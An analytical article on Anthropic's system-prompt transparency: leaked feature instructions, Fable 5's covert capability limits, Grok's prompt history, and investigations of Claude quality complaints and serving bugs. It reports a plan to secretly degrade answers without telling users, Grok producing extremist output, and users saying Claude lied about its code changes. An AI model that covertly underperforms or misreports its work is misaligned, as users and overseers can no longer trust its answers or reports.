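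Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence, because news had just broken that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over training on song lyrics. The lawsuit may explain why the rule entered the main prompt, but Anthropic had already written a version of it by May 2025, when Willison found a ban on quoting lyrics "in ANY form" in a leaked copy of Claude's search instructions. Anthropic did not publish those instructions, so the ban appears in the archive more than a year late.

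### What Anthropic leaves out

Those search instructions are part of the largest gap in the archive, the unpublished blocks that Anthropic's software adds to the core prompt for whichever features are on, including web search, memory and file creation. Willison counted 6,471 tokens of search instructions in the leaked Claude 4 prompt, more than a quarter of the complete text, which Breunig put at about 23,000 tokens.

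The missing text can affect ordinary users. In a leaked copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt, Breunig found detailed rules that treat income, debts and account balances as sensitive but allow Claude to store rent and mortgage payments. He also found that Anthropic had replaced a numerical guide to how many searches Claude should run for a question with a general instruction to use as many as needed and no more. A change like that could make answers noticeably better or worse without appearing in the public log.

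Omissions can also make the published changes misleading. In the core prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic told Claude to give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation. The Fable 5.1 version doesn't mention ending conversations, and according to Willison's automated summary, Anthropic had replaced the procedure. When he asked Fable 5.1, it described detailed rules for ending a chat and attributed them to a separate block that Anthropic doesn't publish. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, so this isn't proof, but an unpublished block is a more likely explanation than Claude inventing a procedure that happens to match a real feature.

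Asking Claude is one of the few ways to fill these gaps. In April 2026 Willison asked it for an exact copy of its tool descriptions and got a list of 23 tools, including ones for weather, recipes and sports data. He considered the descriptions arguably more important than the published prompt for anyone who wants to make full use of Claude. Anthropic's log also omits the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork. Albert never promised those, since he mentioned only Claude.ai and the mobile apps, but the log is no help to someone whose complaint concerns Claude Code.

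### Fable 5's hidden limits

In June 2026 Anthropic went beyond leaving instructions unpublished. The original system card for Fable 5, quoted at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic would deliberately weaken the model's answers to some requests about building frontier AI, such as designing specialised chips or the infrastructure for large training runs. Fable 5 would still reply, and the user would not learn that the answer had been weakened.

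Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt text that reached the model; steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity while it runs; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. None of this broke Albert's promise, which covered default prompts, but a researcher who got a poor answer and checked the archive would have found nothing wrong there.

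Researchers protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the critics included safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

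Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised. It explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these must be robust and take time to build, whereas invisible ones can be narrower and ready sooner (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). This makes sense as engineering, but users can't report the mistakes of a limit they can't see, so Anthropic would have had to find nearly all of them itself.

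Since then, flagged requests have triggered the same visible fallback as Fable 5's other classifiers, and the API returns a reason for the refusal. Anthropic recorded the change in the system card's changelog on June 11 and replaced the original description, but it kept the restriction. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the terms of service forbid using Claude to build competing systems and that Anthropic did not want to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered the restriction legitimate but the concealment a serious mistake. His view seems fairer, since a company may decline to help its rivals but shouldn't pretend to be helping them.

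### Grok's published prompts

Elon Musk's company xAI also publishes system prompts for its chatbot, Grok, although Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to do so for its chat products. In May 2025, after Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. xAI's GitHub page still listed the prompts in September 2026.

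Willison knew that xAI published Grok's prompts. When xAI revised them in July 2025 because the chatbot had been calling itself "MechaHitler", Willison (2025) linked to the new text. He may have discounted xAI because its published record was unreliable. That month, xAI explained a run of antisemitic posts by quoting a line from Grok's prompt about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, and Willison found that the line had never appeared in the published history. He attributed the omission to xAI copying its prompts across by hand.

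xAI also publishes its system prompts, but it started after a scandal of its own, so Wiggers's hope that Anthropic's example would push competitors to publish has mostly failed. Anthropic's archive has gaps but is more dependable than xAI's. Anthropic leaves out whole categories of instructions and acknowledges that it publishes only a core version, whereas xAI left a crucial line out of a prompt it had supposedly made public.

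## Complaints that Claude had got worse

Albert announced the prompt log during an argument over whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got worse. A Reddit user, NextgenAITrading, had written that Claude "absolutely got dumbed down recently". According to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*, the poster complained that Claude now forgot tasks quickly and struggled with basic coding, and had cancelled a subscription over it. Many commenters agreed, which the poster took as evidence. The poster suspected a fault in "the Web UI", meaning Claude.ai, and was "sick of being gaslit and told that it's not".

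Albert answered on August 26, 2024, in the Reddit message about the log. He wrote that an "initial investigation does not show any widespread issues" and assured readers that Anthropic had not changed the model or the inference pipeline. He asked anyone who noticed something "specific or replicable" to press the thumbs-down button on the reply.

Some people outside Reddit thought the complainers were imagining the decline. In an online exchange with Willison and Adams, Alex Bradbury noted that a substantial share of users on r/ClaudeAI, Reddit's Claude forum, were convinced that the model had got much worse in recent weeks. Willison called the belief a "superstition" and pointed to a similar denial from April.

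The April complaints concerned Claude 3, then about six weeks old. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a fixed file, which tens of thousands of identical servers loaded and never altered (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He said the servers all ran the same software and that Anthropic hadn't changed the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote. The Decoder reported that some users later found Claude back to normal, though if Clinton was right, the model had never changed.

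But Clinton didn't mention the system prompt, which Anthropic had changed. It added the line about web links in mid-March, after the launch and about a month before his statement. One sentence about links is unlikely to have made Claude worse at much else, but it does mean that Claude in the apps had changed slightly since launch.

### What Albert's reply left open

Albert said without qualification that Anthropic had made no changes. His statement about the investigation is weaker, because "initial" and "widespread" both limit it. A fault that affects one request in a hundred isn't widespread, but on a popular service it would still give many people bad answers.

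Some users would have had good reason to think Claude had got worse even if nothing had been wrong with it. A model picks each word partly at random, so its successes and failures sometimes cluster by chance. If Claude solves a certain kind of coding problem four times in five, someone who gives it five such problems in an evening has about a 6% chance of seeing it fail on three or more. Among 10,000 such people, nearly 600 would see this, and they are the most likely to post on Reddit.

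The system prompt is a less likely cause of the August complaints than of the April ones. The 3.5 Sonnet prompt that Anthropic published was dated July 12, so if the log was complete, the core text had not changed for six weeks. The unpublished feature instructions could still have changed, and the Reddit poster did blame the website.

The developer Schmalbach complained that Claude was forcing users into a "concise mode" because of high demand. He also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had insisted on Lex Fridman's podcast that the company never switches to lower-quality models under heavy load. Both could be true, since a concise mode can shorten answers without changing the model.

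Albert's assurance that the pipeline had not changed would rule out a fault introduced by a change, but not an older fault that had only started to matter. A fault can be present in software for months and do damage only when traffic shifts or someone edits nearby code.

### Sceptics and users

Clifford Adams, in the exchange with Bradbury and Willison, guessed that people were becoming more critical. At first they overlook a chatbot's flaws because its ability to write a sonnet about a pirate duck seems magical. Later they notice that the sonnet doesn't quite follow the rules. The Decoder made a similar argument and added that its own reliable prompts sometimes produced poor results, though asking again usually fixed them. Users had also accused OpenAI of weakening ChatGPT in 2023, which OpenAI denied. The same accusation against two companies makes a common psychological cause more plausible,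 but both companies could also have had similar technical problems.

The users' best argument was that they had no way to check whether Claude had got worse. Albert's thumbs-down button sent evidence to Anthropic but gave users none. Chance variation in Claude's answers also made it hard for them to supply anything "replicable". They could have tested the model through the API, but the original complaint was about the website. Agreement from hundreds of strangers is weak evidence, since a thread with that title attracts people who already agree. A user who had scored Claude on thirty saved prompts in June, and again in August, would have had a much stronger case than the whole thread, but few people keep such records of a product they are happy with.

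The sceptics probably had the stronger case on the evidence available in August 2024. But their case depended on Anthropic's ability to notice problems, which two later episodes tested. Both episodes involved other models, so neither shows that Albert's statement was false.

### Three bugs in 2025

In late August 2025, developers began complaining that Claude had become "significantly dumber" and had started to "lie about the changes it made to code", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude code*. Some suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling the model or serving a cheaper, compressed version. Others blamed users for letting their conversations grow too long and their programs too complicated.

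Anthropic first admitted to a fault in one model, Claude Opus 4.1. In a status notice copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), it said that an update to the inference software had made the model's answers worse from August 25 to August 28. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) found this notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, but this one was genuine.

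Anthropic also wrote in the notice that "we often make changes" to improve efficiency, while intending to keep the quality of the replies the same. This makes Albert's assurance a little harder to interpret. Anthropic may have left its pipeline alone for the roughly two months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release and August 2024, or Albert may have meant that it had made no change that ought to affect the answers. If he meant the latter, his statement depended on Anthropic's judgement of which changes were harmless, and that judgement proved wrong in 2025.

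The full explanation came on September 17. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, described three bugs that overlapped in time.

One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) of a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the problem much worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The routing was also "sticky", which meant that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. One user could therefore have problems all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing, and they could reasonably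 disagree about how serious the problem was. The bug also undermines Clinton's argument from 2024, which relied on every server being identical.

Another bug, a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips, began on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so users saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English replies, or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic rolled back the change on September 2.

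The remaining bug was the subtlest. Before choosing each token, the system narrows the candidates to the most probable ones, which Anthropic found using a fast method called approximate top-k. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. In the ibuprofen example, the lost token might be the first digit of the correct dose. The fault came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

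In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem with dropped tokens, which also hid this bug. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Nothing suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had this bug in August 2024. But the case shows that a serving fault can stay hidden for months, and an engineer who looked only for recent changes to the approximate method would have missed it.

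Anthropic's tests failed to catch the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores held up while users were getting worse answers. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those that users had not reported as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's traffic change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of ordinary unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically.

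These failures cast more doubt on Albert's first sentence than on his second. If Anthropic's tests in 2025 could miss a fault that affected up to 16% of requests to a model, an initial investigation in 2024 could well have missed a smaller one. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next wave of complaints was mostly about Claude Code. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote on GitHub that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described the post as widely shared. VentureBeat reported that some users complained of "AI shrinkflation", meaning the same price for a weaker product. Others accused Anthropic of weakening Claude on purpose.

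Anthropic staff denied that Claude had got worse. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied to a user's detailed analysis. He said that one suspicious change only hid Claude's thinking from the screen and did not affect the thinking itself. He may well have been right about that change, but users could still have been right about the results.

In a report of April 23, 2026, Anthropic traced the decline to three changes in the software around the models. The changes affected Claude Code, Cowork and a toolkit for developers, but not the API.

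On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had led to "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change in a message inside the program, and they could switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, saying that it had been the wrong tradeoff.

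The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning lasted from March 26 to April 10. It also made each request take more computing power, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find the cause.

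On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

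That 3% is the only measured loss in the report, and it explains very little of the anger. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash over reports of performance* (Nolan, 2026) described the complaints on April 14, two days before Anthropic introduced the length limit. Those earlier complaints must have had other causes, most likely the lower effort setting and the lost reasoning, and Anthropic gave no figure for the harm from either.

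In the same report, Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is accurate if "models" means the trained weights. But Anthropic had knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent answers in exchange for speed, which a customer who cared about the answers would reasonably call a deliberate reduction in quality.

Willison, who had called such beliefs a superstition in 2024, now wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Fortune quoted one customer who appreciated the report but did not trust that Anthropic had fixed everything.

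### What a prompt log would have revealed

With a public log in April 2024, users could have seen the new line about web links and judged whether it mattered. The new log in August had no earlier versions for them to compare.

The log of published prompts would have been almost useless in 2025, because the bugs were in the routing, the server configuration and the compiler. A user who checked it could at most have ruled out the published prompt as the cause.

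In 2026, neither the default effort level nor the code that discarded Claude's reasoning was part of the prompt. The length limit was in Claude Code's prompt, which Anthropic's log doesn't include. The log's chat prompt for Opus 4.7 is dated April 16, the day the limit took effect, so a Claude Code user looking there for an explanation would have found a new prompt that didn't apply to Claude Code.

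If Anthropic had published the Claude Code prompt too, users could have spotted the limit that day and tested it by running the same tasks through the API with and without the sentence. They would have needed to test it, because a request to keep replies short looks harmless, and Anthropic's own staff had tested it for weeks without noticing that it made Claude worse at programming. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to that prompt, though it did not promise to publish the changes.
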